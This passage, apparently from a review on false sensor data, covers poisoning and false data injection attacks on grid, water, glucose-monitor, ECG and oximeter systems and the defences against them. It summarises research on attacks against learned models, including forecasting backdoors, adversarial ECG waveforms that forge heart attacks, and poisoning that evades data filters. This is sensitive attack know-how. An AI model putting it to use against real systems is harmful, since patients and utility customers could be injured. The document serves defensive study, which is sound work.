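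These are severe attacks. The attacker knows the true loads, the line flows and the layout of the network. A town whose reported demand rises by half at noon would look odd to anyone who compared it with the day before. Verma and colleagues also assume that the operator carries out the software's solution, but a person told to cut off 3% of demand on an ordinary afternoon might question the data first.

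Subtler attacks can still cause large errors in estimated demand. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a simulated grid with 300 buses, 87 of which had sensors. The attacker knew nothing about the network's layout and learned from past readings how to alter new ones. When the attacker controlled nine of the 87, the errors in estimated demand at each bus added up to 16% of total demand. This measure counts each misplaced megawatt twice, once where it is missing and once where it appears, so the control centre assigned roughly 8% of demand to the wrong buses.

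The total was almost right. Potential overgeneration and undergeneration averaged only about 15 MW each across all the attacks, so an operator who checked total demand against total generation would notice little. Because Islam and colleagues did not simulate dispatch, their result shows how wrong the map can be but not the consequences of the error.

### When the forecast is the learned part

Machine learning has a larger role in forecasting demand and solar output, which operators need to plan ahead. An error of 10 MW in the forecast for three in the morning may cost very little, while the same error at the evening peak can mean buying power at the highest price of the day. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor for forecasting models that exploits this difference. The method finds the hours when an error would do the most harm, then trains the model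 to produce a damaging but realistic forecast for those hours when a trigger appears in the recent data. In simulation, it caused larger operating losses than an earlier backdoor, although it distorted the forecast less. A utility that judges its models by average forecast error could therefore miss the more harmful of two faults.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, traced how false input to a learned forecast led to a failed restoration plan. They simulated a local power network after a blackout. The network is split into four sections that restart separately and in stages. Neural networks predict demand from the previous 72 hours of consumption and weather data, and the operator uses the predictions to decide what to reconnect at each stage. The attacker alters the weather data, which often comes from outside services,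 but not the meter readings.

In the worst-affected section, altering four weather values was enough to make the plan fail, leaving 81% of demand without power. In two others, 22% and 1% of demand went unmet, and the fourth restarted normally. Timing explains much of the difference. During a restart, few generators are running, and each can raise its output only by a limited amount per stage. In one test of the worst-affected section, actual demand was 2,844 kilowatts, less than 1% above the forecast of 2,822, and the generators could not cover the gap.

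Ordinary forecasts are often wrong by more than 1%, so a plan this tight could fail even without an attacker. Chao and colleagues recommend keeping more generation in reserve, which would help with both forecast errors and attacks. The 81% figure is also based on the assumption that a stage fails completely if it can't go exactly as planned. A human operator might reconnect fewer customers and carry on.

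### How the harm spreads

A single household's meter has almost no influence on the grid. Shifting reported demand by 126 MW would take 126,000 meters, each misreporting by one kilowatt. In *Neural Network-Based Detection and Multi-Class Classification of FDI Attacks*, Sen and Basnet (2025) warn that home energy networks are an attractive entry point for attackers because their security is weak, and that false data from them could disturb the wider grid. Their experiments cover only detection, using synthetic household data, and do not measure any effect on a grid. Such a disturbance is more plausible if every meter of a popular model has the same flaw.

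A few false readings harm many more people when they reach a shared controller. In Cologne, at most twenty phantom cars on one approach to a junction delayed everyone on the other three. An ambulance that waited with the other traffic would lose about 12 seconds at each such junction, or two minutes over ten. Many cities give emergency vehicles priority at signals, but an ambulance still has to get past the cars in front of it. Eghtesad and colleagues call delay to emergency responders the most critical effect of routing attacks, although they measured only total travel time.

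A false reading in one system can also disrupt others whose sensors are accurate. If a falsely reported queue causes one junction to hold traffic back, sensors at the next junction will correctly report an unusual gap and then a surge of vehicles. Saleh and colleagues leave open whether linked signals would contain the disturbance or make it worse. A power cut caused by false meter data would stop traffic lights and water pumps that have no backup supply. None of these studies simulated failures spreading across several kinds of infrastructure, so there is no good estimate of how likely this is.

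### The 2026 attacks on water systems

In July 2026, hackers attacked water systems in several US states using a more direct method than deceiving a model. Some utilities took their systems offline, switched to manual operation and told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran (Jones, 2026, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*).

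NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that the campaign compromised hundreds of US facilities and affected thousands of devices across more than two dozen countries. The hackers used new malware that communicates directly with industrial devices exposed to the internet. They locked operators out of some systems and quietly changed machinery settings. In September, Antipov's Russian-language news report *Иностранные хакеры меняли настройки насосов в двух водоканалах* (2026) described foreign hackers changing pump settings at two water utilities, again through equipment directly accessible from the internet.

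In the July campaign, operators lost control of equipment, and those who didn't notice the changes also no longer knew how their machines were set. The hackers also interfered with control at the two utilities in Antipov's report. None of these accounts attributes the harm to false readings reaching a learned model. The Google Maps cart is a closer example, and it involved no break-in.

If someone changes a pump's setting, the operator can still see the result on an accurate pressure sensor. If someone falsifies the pressure reading instead, the pump may respond to a problem that doesn't exist while every setting looks correct. An attacker who did both could change how the plant runs and hide the effect.

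Hackers who change equipment settings can also contaminate training data, even when every sensor reading is accurate. If they ran a pump at the wrong pressure for a week and nobody noticed, an anomaly detector trained on that week's logs as examples of normal operation would learn not to flag that pressure.

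## What false readings do to glucose, heart and hospital monitors

A false reading in a medical monitor usually affects only one patient, but it can lead to injury in far fewer steps than a false reading in a power grid. An insulin pump can act on a false glucose reading within minutes, even while the wearer is asleep.

### The arithmetic of a wrong dose

Insulin lowers blood glucose, which most people with diabetes try to keep between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/l), or 70 to 180 mg/dl in US units. With too little insulin, glucose rises, and a severe shortage can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, coma and death.

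A simple rule for correcting high glucose is

dose = (reading − target) / sensitivity − insulin on board

Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose. Insulin on board is the part of earlier doses that has not acted yet.

Suppose the target is 6 mmol/l, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2, and no insulin is still active from earlier doses. A reading of 14 leads to a dose of 4 units, which would bring a true level of 14 down to 6. If the true level is already 6, the patient has received enough insulin to lower it by 8. The liver releases some glucose as the level falls, so it won't reach zero. But just over one unit would take this patient below 3.9, and four could cause a severe low unless the patient eats.

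Subtracting insulin on board stops the software from repeating the mistake every five minutes. At the next false reading of 14, the formula gives 8/2 − 4 = 0, so no more insulin is delivered. But this protection fades as the insulin acts. If half of it has acted two hours later and the sensor still reads 14, the formula gives another 2 units.

A cap on the dose limits the damage more directly. If the software never allows more than 1 unit of correction insulin to be active at once, the calculated low in this example is 4 mmol/l, just inside the usual range. But if the patient's glucose really is 14, the same cap would let it fall only to 12 until the first unit wears off and the software can give more. Designers therefore have to balance protection from false highs against slower treatment of real ones.

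Alarms offer limited protection because a low-glucose alarm normally relies on the same sensor. If the sensor reads 14 mmol/l while the patient's glucose falls to 3, the alarm does not sound. An alarm for implausibly fast changes would catch a sudden jump from 6 to 14, but not a drift of 0.1 mmol/l a minute, which would reach 14 in 80 minutes. The patient's symptoms and a fingerstick blood test do not depend on the sensor, so they can reveal the error if the patient is awake and suspects something.

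### A real sensor and a virtual patient

In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tested a false data injection attack on a commercial continuous glucose monitor (CGM), using a simulated patient so that no one was at risk. Every minute, a simulator calculates the patient's glucose, and two pumps mix a glucose solution and a salt buffer to match it. The mixture flows past the CGM, which sends its reading through a phone to the OpenAPS dosing algorithm. The simulator then uses the insulin dose and the patient's true glucose to calculate the next glucose level.

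In the attack, a custom phone app overwrote the sensor's values with higher ones. The researchers measured the sensor's mean error as

mean error = average of |reading − true glucose| / true glucose

It was 3.6% in three normal runs and 18.8% in three runs with the attack. OpenAPS recommended more insulin under attack, with a spike about 100 minutes into the run.

An error of 18.8% might not look like tampering. Bird and colleagues give 10% to 20% as the typical thresholds for CGM performance, so the attacked sensor could still have met a 20% threshold. Ordinary errors go in both directions and partly cancel out over several doses, but the attacker pushed the readings upward during a chosen period.

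The sensor's own checks did not stop the attack either. A CGM typically shuts down when its readings are anomalous or change too fast, but this one kept running, even though the attack occasionally let a true value through. Bird and colleagues reported the flaw to the manufacturer.

All the runs used the same virtual adult, the same 60-gram meal and a simulated insulin pump, so there was no real person who might have felt unwell and checked. The researchers write that such an attack could be life-threatening if nobody detected it, but they measured a change in dosing, not injury. The experiment is best read as proof that a false value can pass from a real sensor through real wireless links to an insulin recommendation.

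### Why false highs and false lows differ

A constant sensor error has a simple long-term effect in a closed loop. The controller adjusts insulin until the reading reaches the target, so if nothing else intervenes,

true glucose = target − sensor error

With a target of 6 mmol/l, a sensor that reads 3 too high would keep the patient's glucose at 3, which is dangerously low, while one that reads 3 too low would keep it at 9, still within the usual range. False lows do serious harm when the error is larger or lasts long enough for the patient to miss a lot of insulin.

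Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors have had both faults, without an attacker in either case. In 2024, Abbott found that some sensors from three production lots could read too high, and warned that patients might take insulin they did not need (Abbott, 2024). The California Department of Public Health's *Abbott Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Component Of The Freestyle Libre 3* adds that a falsely normal or high reading could also delay recognition of low glucose.

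In November 2025, Abbott warned that some sensors had the opposite fault and could read too low for an extended period, which could lead people to eat extra carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. Carbon had built up in these sensors during manufacture. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA confirms recalls for Abbott CGM sensors* puts the number affected at about 3 million, and the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Recall Alert* (2026) traces the fault to one of several production lines. An automated pump can make a false low worse by suspending insulin. Some recalled Tandem pumps also suspend insulin when they wrongly detect a blockage, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026).

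The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put both Libre 3 recalls in its most serious class. The figures below come from two FDA notices, *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* for the 2024 fault and *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* for the later one.

| | 2024 recall | 2025–26 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Too high | Too low |
| Likely wrong response | Too much insulin; a real low missed | Too little insulin; too much carbohydrate |
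| Serious injuries reported | 2 (reported as injuries) | 860 by 7 January 2026 |
| Deaths reported | None | 7 |

The 2024 fault affected a small number of sensors distributed in about two weeks, while the later one affected millions, so the difference in these counts does not show that false lows are more dangerous. The 860 injuries reported among 3 million sensors amount to about one for every 3,500, but the actual risk may differ because some affected sensors may have gone unused and some injuries unreported.

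The FDA describes the injuries and deaths as "associated with" the fault, which is weaker than saying the fault caused them. People with diabetes can have dangerously high glucose for other reasons, such as illness or a missed dose. To establish the cause of a particular death, an investigator would need the sensor's readings, a blood measurement from around the same time and a record of what the patient did in response. The FDA had 736 reports of serious injury by 14 November 2025, ten days before Abbott wrote to customers, and 124 more by January, while the number of reported deaths stayed at seven. Publicity affects the injury count, and some of the later reports may describe earlier events that patients only then connected to their sensors.

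Despite this uncertainty, the recalls are the strongest evidence so far that false readings from health sensors harm people on a large scale. No attack on a glucose monitor has a comparable record of harm.

### Alarms that need two sensors to agree

Bedside heart monitors raise many false alarms. In intensive care, the false alarm rate can reach 86%. A common remedy is to sound an alarm only when the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, agrees with an optical pulse sensor, usually on a finger.

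Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used hospital recordings to measure the benefits and drawbacks of this rule. They built a simple monitor to detect a stopped heart, a very slow heartbeat and a very fast one, then compared its alarms with expert judgements.

| Alarm | Real emergencies caught, ECG alone | Real emergencies caught, both signals | False alarms raised, ECG alone | False alarms raised, both signals |
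|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped heart | 88% | 65% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Very slow heartbeat | 85% | 56% | 42% | 0% |
| Very fast heartbeat | 82% | 20% | 40% | 20% (1 of 5) |

The rule removes most false alarms but misses more emergencies even without an attacker. It also lets an attacker who controls either signal suppress alarms, just as an attacker who controls either the camera or the LiDAR can hide an obstacle when both must detect it. When the researchers replaced two seconds of the pulse signal with older genuine data, the monitor lost 38% of the alarms it would otherwise have raised. The same attack could not affect a monitor that used the ECG alone.

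Two seconds is enough because the alarms depend on unbroken sequences. The alarm for a fast heartbeat requires 17 consecutive beats above 140 a minute, which takes about seven seconds, so a short run of slower beats in the middle restarts the count.

Replaying older data in both signals at once suppressed 48% of alarms. Every replayed heartbeat was real and the two signals agreed with each other, so the six learned detectors did little better than guessing. They scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The alarm percentages come from only 47 ten-second windows that would have triggered an alarm. A monitor that runs continuously could still raise the alarm a few seconds later, so an attacker would have to keep replaying data for as long as the emergency lasted.

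A model trained to identify the cause of an alarm could itself do harm. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained one to sort unusual signals into attacks, faults and real medical events. It was very good at recognising attacks, but of 92 windows with a real event, it labelled 71 as attacks, 19 as faults and only two correctly. A hospital that used such a model to silence alarms labelled as attacks or faults would silence nearly all the alarms for real events. Giving the model more examples of real events improved it only modestly.

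### A forged heart attack

In these tests, a fixed rule decided whether to sound the alarm. Other software uses a neural network to diagnose the patient from the ECG. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, looked for a single waveform that would mislead such a network when added to almost any patient's recording:

choose v to maximise the average of loss(f(x + v), correct diagnosis)

Here x is a recording, f is the model and v is the added waveform. They limited v to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead (one of the ECG's traces), and kept it smooth so it would look like part of a heartbeat instead of electrical noise.

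The table shows how often the waveform changed the model's answer. The comparison is an existing attack method, filtered afterwards to meet the same limits.

| Model and recordings | Jia and Liao's waveform | Existing method |
|---|---|---|
| The model used to design the waveform | 82% | 80% |
| A second type of model, same dataset | 58% | 17% |
| A third type of model, same dataset | 31% | 35% |
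| Recordings from a second dataset | 29% | 25% |
| Recordings from a third dataset | 35% | 31% |

An attacker with a copy of the model can expect to succeed about 80% of the time. Without a copy, the chance of success depends heavily on how similar the target is, and the new method has a clear advantage in only one of the four cases.

In 90% of successful attacks, the model diagnosed a heart attack. The added waveform raised the ST segment, the part of the trace after the main spike. A raised ST segment is a standard sign of a blocked artery, and doctors look for a rise of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 millivolts, depending on the lead and the patient. The added waveform was that large, so it might mislead a cardiologist too. The likely harm is unnecessary emergency treatment, although an attack designed to hide a heart attack would be worse.

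Training on recordings altered with a mixture of smooth waveforms and ordinary adversarial noise helped the model resist 90% of these attacks, but its accuracy on clean recordings was only 71%.

Ordinary noise is much less harmful than a waveform designed to deceive. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) added random noise and slow drift to ECGs, and its heartbeat classifier got worse only gradually as the noise rose to a quarter of the signal's power. In this test, the researchers kept the true position of every heartbeat, which noise could also have obscured. They separately examined errors in finding heartbeats.

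Good results on noisy vital signs can mean little if the test is too easy. Sensor noise, drift, missing values and even reversed time sequences barely affected the model in *A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring*. Its labels were synthetic and closely followed fixed thresholds, and the paper warns against expecting the same robustness in a hospital. Corrupting the clinical notes that accompanied the readings reduced the model's accuracy to 65.9%.

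### Could someone do this at the sensor?

Jia and Liao altered stored recordings, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins assume an attacker between the sensor and the patient record. Making the same changes at the sensor itself would be harder but may be possible.

Radio interference is one. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025) explains how it could affect armbands that read muscle signals. An amplifier is never perfectly linear, so its output is roughly

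output = A₁ × input + A₂ × input²

If the attacker slowly varies the strength of a fast radio signal, the squared term contains that slow variation. The armband's filters remove the fast part and leave a slow wave that looks like a signal from the body. ECG amplifiers also have small nonlinearities, so the same method should work on them. However, the waveform in Jia and Liao's attack differs between leads, and a single transmitter would probably induce similar waveforms in all of them. The attacker would also need to be close to poorly shielded wires.

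An attacker can use light to fool an optical pulse sensor. *HHK* (2026), a paper on securing wearable devices, cites a 2025 attack that uses a liquid crystal to imitate a heartbeat. Someone who can put a device in front of a patient's sensor could presumably also remove the sensor, so this attack matters more for systems that identify people by their pulse than for bedside monitors.

A network attack is the more realistic threat to a hospital monitor. In January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. Its software sent patient data outside the hospital and connected to a fixed internet address from which someone could overwrite the monitor's files. An attacker who exploited these flaws could make the monitor show false vital signs or stop working. The agencies advised hospitals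 to disconnect the monitors from their networks, and the FDA said it knew of no injuries or deaths linked to the flaws.

A more recent recall concerns Abbott's Lingo, a glucose-tracking app and sensor. Recall Atlas' *Lingo Biosensor App recall (Abbott Diabetes Care, Dec 2026)* (2026), which copies FDA data, dates the recall to 2 December 2026 and gives two reasons: a "security vulnerability issue" and a loss of connection between sensor and app. It doesn't describe the vulnerability, which could concern privacy rather than altered readings. Abbott launched Lingo for adults who don't take insulin, according to Close Concerns' *Abbott expands Lingo's availability to Android devices in the US*. A false high should therefore not lead these users directly to an insulin overdose.

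### An oxygen error that a model can learn

Pulse oximeters can introduce errors into medical records for years, even when nobody has attacked them and no part is broken. An oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device's built-in correction does not fully account for it.

Small errors in pulse oximeter readings can affect treatment because doctors often act on a threshold. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip models from NHS England's scheme for monitoring COVID patients at home. At the same true oxygen level, they read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. If the true level is 89% and treatment starts below 90%, an error of 1.5 points raises the reading to 90.5%, and the patient isn't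 treated.

*Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) found that oximeters read 90% or more while the true oxygen level was below 90% in 6.6% of observations on people with light skin and 18.9% on people with dark skin. The direction of the error varies between devices and patients. In a study reported by the American College of Cardiology (2025), oximeters read too low on average but too high in 20% of observations, and that share differed between skin pigment groups.

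What a model learns from such readings depends on whether it can tell the groups apart. Suppose engineers train a model to estimate blood oxygen, using oximeter readings as the correct answers, and the readings are 1.5 points too high for 20% of patients. If the model can distinguish those patients, it will read 1.5 points too high for them; otherwise, it will read too high for everyone by the average error, about 0.3 points.

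Leaving race out of the data does not ensure the second outcome, because models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, *Bias in vital signs?*, 2025).

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a model that estimates blood oxygen from breathing and radio signals, which don't depend directly on skin colour. The model learned from oximeter readings, which were higher on average for Black participants than for white ones. Its estimates differed less between the two groups, a hopeful sign that it did not copy the whole bias. Only blood samples could show whether the estimates were right, because a test against oximeter readings would count a corrected estimate as an error.

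Some models use oximeter readings to predict hospital patients' outcomes. The outcome itself, such as whether the patient died, doesn't depend on the sensor, but a falsely healthy reading can still make the model underestimate the risk. In a dataset of 163,396 paired oximeter and blood measurements, models generally predicted better with the blood values. For patients whose oximeters read at least 3 points too high, the share of deaths that the models predicted fell from 63% to 59%.

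False readings can also affect treatment records. If a falsely high reading leads a nurse to withhold oxygen, the record shows a patient with a normal reading who received no oxygen. A model trained to predict who needs oxygen would be trained on that record as a correct example. Replacing the oximeter would fix future readings, but the old decision would still be in the training data.

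## Protecting the training data and the model learned from it

Engineers can keep some false readings out of the training data and limit the influence of those that get in. They also need a way to withdraw a model that has already learned from false readings.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show which device produced a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The device computes a hash, a short code that changes if the record changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If each record also includes the hash of the previous one, deleting or inserting a record leaves a hash that doesn't match the record before it.

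Recordings rarely reach the training set unchanged. Engineers compress them, blur faces and add labels, and any change to the data invalidates the original signature. A custody log therefore stores a new signature for each step, a link to the previous version and the name of the person or program responsible.

Comparing frames with signed originals would expose edits such as the 1,500 altered frames in the *BadDreamer* experiment. It would not expose changes made by a compromised data logger that alters measurements before signing them, one of the routes Burbano and colleagues suggest. Signing the measurements inside the sensor would make those changes detectable too.

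A signature cannot show that a reading is true. A LiDAR that receives false laser pulses signs false points, and a glucose sensor with a manufacturing defect signs wrong glucose values. Pulse fingerprinting tests the light, whereas a signature covers only the data that the sensor has already produced. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that the server in federated learning can verify neither the origin nor the correctness of an update, and signatures would let it verify only the origin. These conclusions follow from how signatures work, not from measurements on a fleet.

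### Independent references

To find out whether a signed reading is true, engineers have to compare it with another source. Maps work well for fixed objects. If a surveyed wall is 30 metres from a parked test car and the LiDAR puts it at 30.3 metres, the sensor has probably drifted. Readings from other vehicles can help with temporary objects, but they are less conclusive. If one car records a parked van and the next ten record an empty road, the van may have left.

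Sensors of the same model are poor references for each other because they can share a fault. Two FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors from the faulty production line might have agreed well with each other, but a blood test would have shown that both read too low.

Automatic labels also need an independent check. In the earlier example of 18 mislabelled clips, a random check of 5% of clips had a 40% chance of missing all 18. Checking about 15% would cut that chance to 5%. It is usually more efficient to check clips in which the camera and LiDAR data conflict, especially if reviewers see the camera image without the automatic label. But checking labels is not enough, because false readings can have correct labels, as in the point-cloud experiment by Lazrag and colleagues.

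### Poison that looks normal

Outlier removal deletes records that are far from the others or that the model fits badly. In the earlier example, it would catch the record that reported ten cars on an empty road and ruined the straight-line fit. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the damage over several records.

Suppose an engineer has 30 accurate records, ten each for one, two and three waiting cars, and deletes any record that is more than one car off the line. An attacker adds ten false records in which the detector reports three cars but the true count is listed as two. Each is exactly one car off, so all ten stay, and the slope falls from 1 to 200/230, or about 0.87. The new line predicts 2.6 cars when the detector reports three, so the false records are now only 0.6 of a car off and look even more normal if the engineer repeats the check.

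Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that poisoned data can evade a broad range of filters. Some flagged records with no close neighbours, and others flagged records that the model fitted badly. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. Both datasets are text, but the reasoning applies to any data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal.

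Many sensor models predict a number, such as a temperature or a traffic count, instead of a category. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on such models that balances damage against the risk of detection. The attack got past existing defences even though it was not tailored to any of them. In some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

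Many filters require engineers to specify in advance how much of the data is false, which is one reason a defence can do harm. If they set a filter to discard 20% of the records when only 5% are false, it will discard genuine records amounting to at least 15% of the dataset. These will tend to be unusual readings, such as the few from icy roads.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also question the common assumption that an attacker controls only a few records. Operators often buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so many devices share the same weakness, and compromising more of them takes little extra effort. The researchers' defence, BayesClean, estimates the uncertainty of each of the model's predictions and uses it to decide which records to reject. It improves on earlier methods when the attack is stealthy and poisons many records.

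A set of verified examples makes cleaning easier, but collecting one can be expensive. According to *SAGE* (2026), filters that work without verified examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data. Some methods need 100 or 1,000 verified clean examples. De-Pois uses 20% of the training data as its verified set by default, and its accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks towards 0.5%. A carmaker could verify 1,000 clips by hand, but not a fifth of everything its fleet records. *SAGE* also uses confirmed poisoned examples, which investigations already produce but other defences don't use.

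### Cleaning road-traffic data

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, tested cleaning methods on real sensor data by adapting 13 backdoor defences to models that forecast road traffic, weather and the condition of electrical transformers. The attacker planted triggers at 3% of time points and in 30% of data channels, each of which holds one variable's readings over time. The table shows results on the traffic data for BackTime, the most advanced of the attacks. A good defence keeps the error on clean data low and moves the forecast away from the attacker's target when the trigger appears.

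| Defence | Error on clean data | Distance from attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Filtering out suspicious samples (Spectral) | 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Removing parts of the network and retraining (Fine-pruning) | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Best earlier method (PDB) | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Filtering did little because it evaluated all the channels in a time window together, and the 70% that were clean masked the poisoned ones. Looking for samples that the model learned unusually fast or slowly also failed, because within a few rounds of training the model fitted poisoned and clean windows about equally well. Fine-pruning and PDB helped somewhat, but both need a set of clean data.

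TimeGuard evaluates each channel separately. It starts training on the readings that look most reliable and gradually adds others, without needing verified data. Its results are much better than those of the other methods, but the last column shows only that the forecast moved away from the attacker's target, and such a forecast can still be wrong.

False labels need a different defense. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) train a classifier while repeatedly flipping the labels of the records that most influence it, so that it relies less on any one of them. This improved accuracy under attack, including on film reviews, but it doesn't address false readings with correct labels.

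### Medians instead of averages

Engineers can also limit how much bad data affects training, on the assumption that some will get through. Suppose seven cars each send an update for one parameter of a shared model. Six send good updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the seventh sends a bad update of 8. The mean of all seven is 2.0, twice the mean of the good updates. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, is 1.04.

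If the bad car sends 1.2 instead of 8, neither method can detect it, but the false value does little harm. Small shifts in the same direction can still add up over many rounds.

A larger fleet does not solve the problem if the share of bad devices stays the same. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives how the trimmed mean's error depends on the size of the system. "Byzantine" refers to devices that may send anything at all, whether because of an attack or a fault. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the result is

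error ≈ α / √n + 1 / √(n × m)

where α is the share of bad devices, n is the number of records per device and m is the number of devices. With 100 records on each of 1,000 devices, 10% of which are bad, the first term is 0.01 and the second about 0.003. Adding more devices reduces only the second term. The median has an additional error of about 1/n, but its guarantee depends on weaker assumptions about the data.

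### How many bad devices are too many?

Robust combination rules need an honest majority. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) therefore defines them only for cases in which less than half the devices are bad. The limit is lower when honest devices have different data, because the server cannot tell a bad device from an honest one with unusual data. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives an upper limit of

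share of bad devices ≤ 1 / (B² + 2)

where B measures how much the honest devices' updates differ relative to their average. If B is 0, the limit is 50%. It falls to 33% if B is 1 and to 17% if B is 2.

Honest devices with unusual data also lose influence. If only five cars in a hundred drive on ice, their updates for icy roads will look like outliers and have little effect on the median. The shared model may then perform poorly on ice even though nobody attacked it. A hospital with unusual patients faces the same problem.

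One remedy is to average the updates in pairs before taking the median, which makes unusual updates less extreme. But one bad device is enough to spoil a pair, so 25 bad devices out of 100, each in a different pair, spoil half of the 50 pairs. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives this as the worst case, in which pairing lowers the tolerable share of bad devices from 50% to 25%. Another remedy is to average each update with the most similar ones, but this comes with a condition that holds only if fewer than about 11% of devices are bad.

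| Rule | Share of bad devices it tolerates | Influence of honest devices with unusual data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | None; a single device can be enough to spoil it | Full |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share removed from each end | None for values that are removed |
| Median | Less than 50% | Very little |
| Median after averaging in pairs | Less than 25% in the worst case | Some, through the pair |

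### Excluding vehicles that keep sending bad updates

A server can also track which devices send suspicious updates. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, tested this on real images from vehicle cameras. They simulated 100 cars that jointly trained a model to recognise road conditions, and 30 of them deliberately mislabelled their images. With plain averaging, the share of waterlogged roads that one model recognised fell from 72% to 45%, and the share it mistook for dry roads rose from 6% to 31%. It also classified 50% of severely uneven roads as smooth, up from 10%.

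A median can fail even when only 30% of the cars are bad, because the server used just 20 randomly chosen cars in each round. The chance that at least ten of the 20 are bad is about 3% in any one round. Over the 60 rounds of training, the chance of at least one such round is about 85%.

FedTrident uses the structure of the neural network's final layer, which has a separate set of parameters for each class. A car that labels water as dry mainly distorts the parameters for those two classes. The server identifies the affected classes, groups the cars by their parameters for those classes and leaves out the suspicious group.

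Each car also has a rating, which starts at 0.80. It rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 after successive bad ones. Three bad rounds in a row from the starting rating lower it to −0.10, which is below the minimum of zero, so the server excludes the car. Each car takes part in about one round in five, so exclusion takes around 15 rounds.

The resulting model performed about as well as one trained without an attack. Compared with the best of the eight alternatives, which included the median and the trimmed mean, FedTrident did 9.49% better on average at recognising the targeted conditions and 4.47% better at avoiding the planted mistake. But the attackers changed only labels, so the test does not show whether the method would detect a car with a spoofed or badly calibrated camera.

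### Guarantees by majority vote

None of these methods guarantees that a particular prediction is safe from poisoning. Voting certificates do, within limits. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. A corrupted record can affect only the model trained on its part. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The number of corrupted parts that cannot change the answer is therefore

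(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. With 70 votes to 30, the answer survives 20 corrupted parts, or 19 if a tie would go to the runner-up. The guarantee holds however clever the poison is. It does not mean that the answer is correct, only that poisoning up to that limit would not have changed it.

In practice, the guarantees hold only for small changes to the training data. On a benchmark of German traffic signs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the predictions would stay the same if up to 20 training images were added or removed. That is roughly 0.05% of the training set, which has about 1,000 images for each of 43 signs.

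The guarantee depends on how engineers split the data. Suppose one car supplies 2,000 records and engineers divide all records at random among 100 parts, each used to train one model. Each part gets about 20 records from that car, so a single faulty sensor can corrupt all 100 models and the guarantee gives no protection. If all of the car's records go into the same part, the sensor can corrupt only one model. Medical data should be split by patient for the same reason.

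Overlapping time windows cause the same problem within a single sensor's data. In the *TimeGuard* experiments, each training example contains 12 past readings and the next 12, so a single reading can appear in 24 examples, which a random split could scatter among 24 parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting certificates to data whose records depend on one another. The main condition is that changing one record must not affect which part another record goes into. Splitting by a fixed vehicle or patient number meets it.

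*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) splits federated data by user because one bad user can corrupt any number of their own records. One test used phone motion sensors from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and standing. With 15 separate groups, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against at most seven bad users. A version with 500 overlapping pairs of users could still guarantee some predictions against eight, but it required far more computing. Using more groups also leaves less data for each model, which lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

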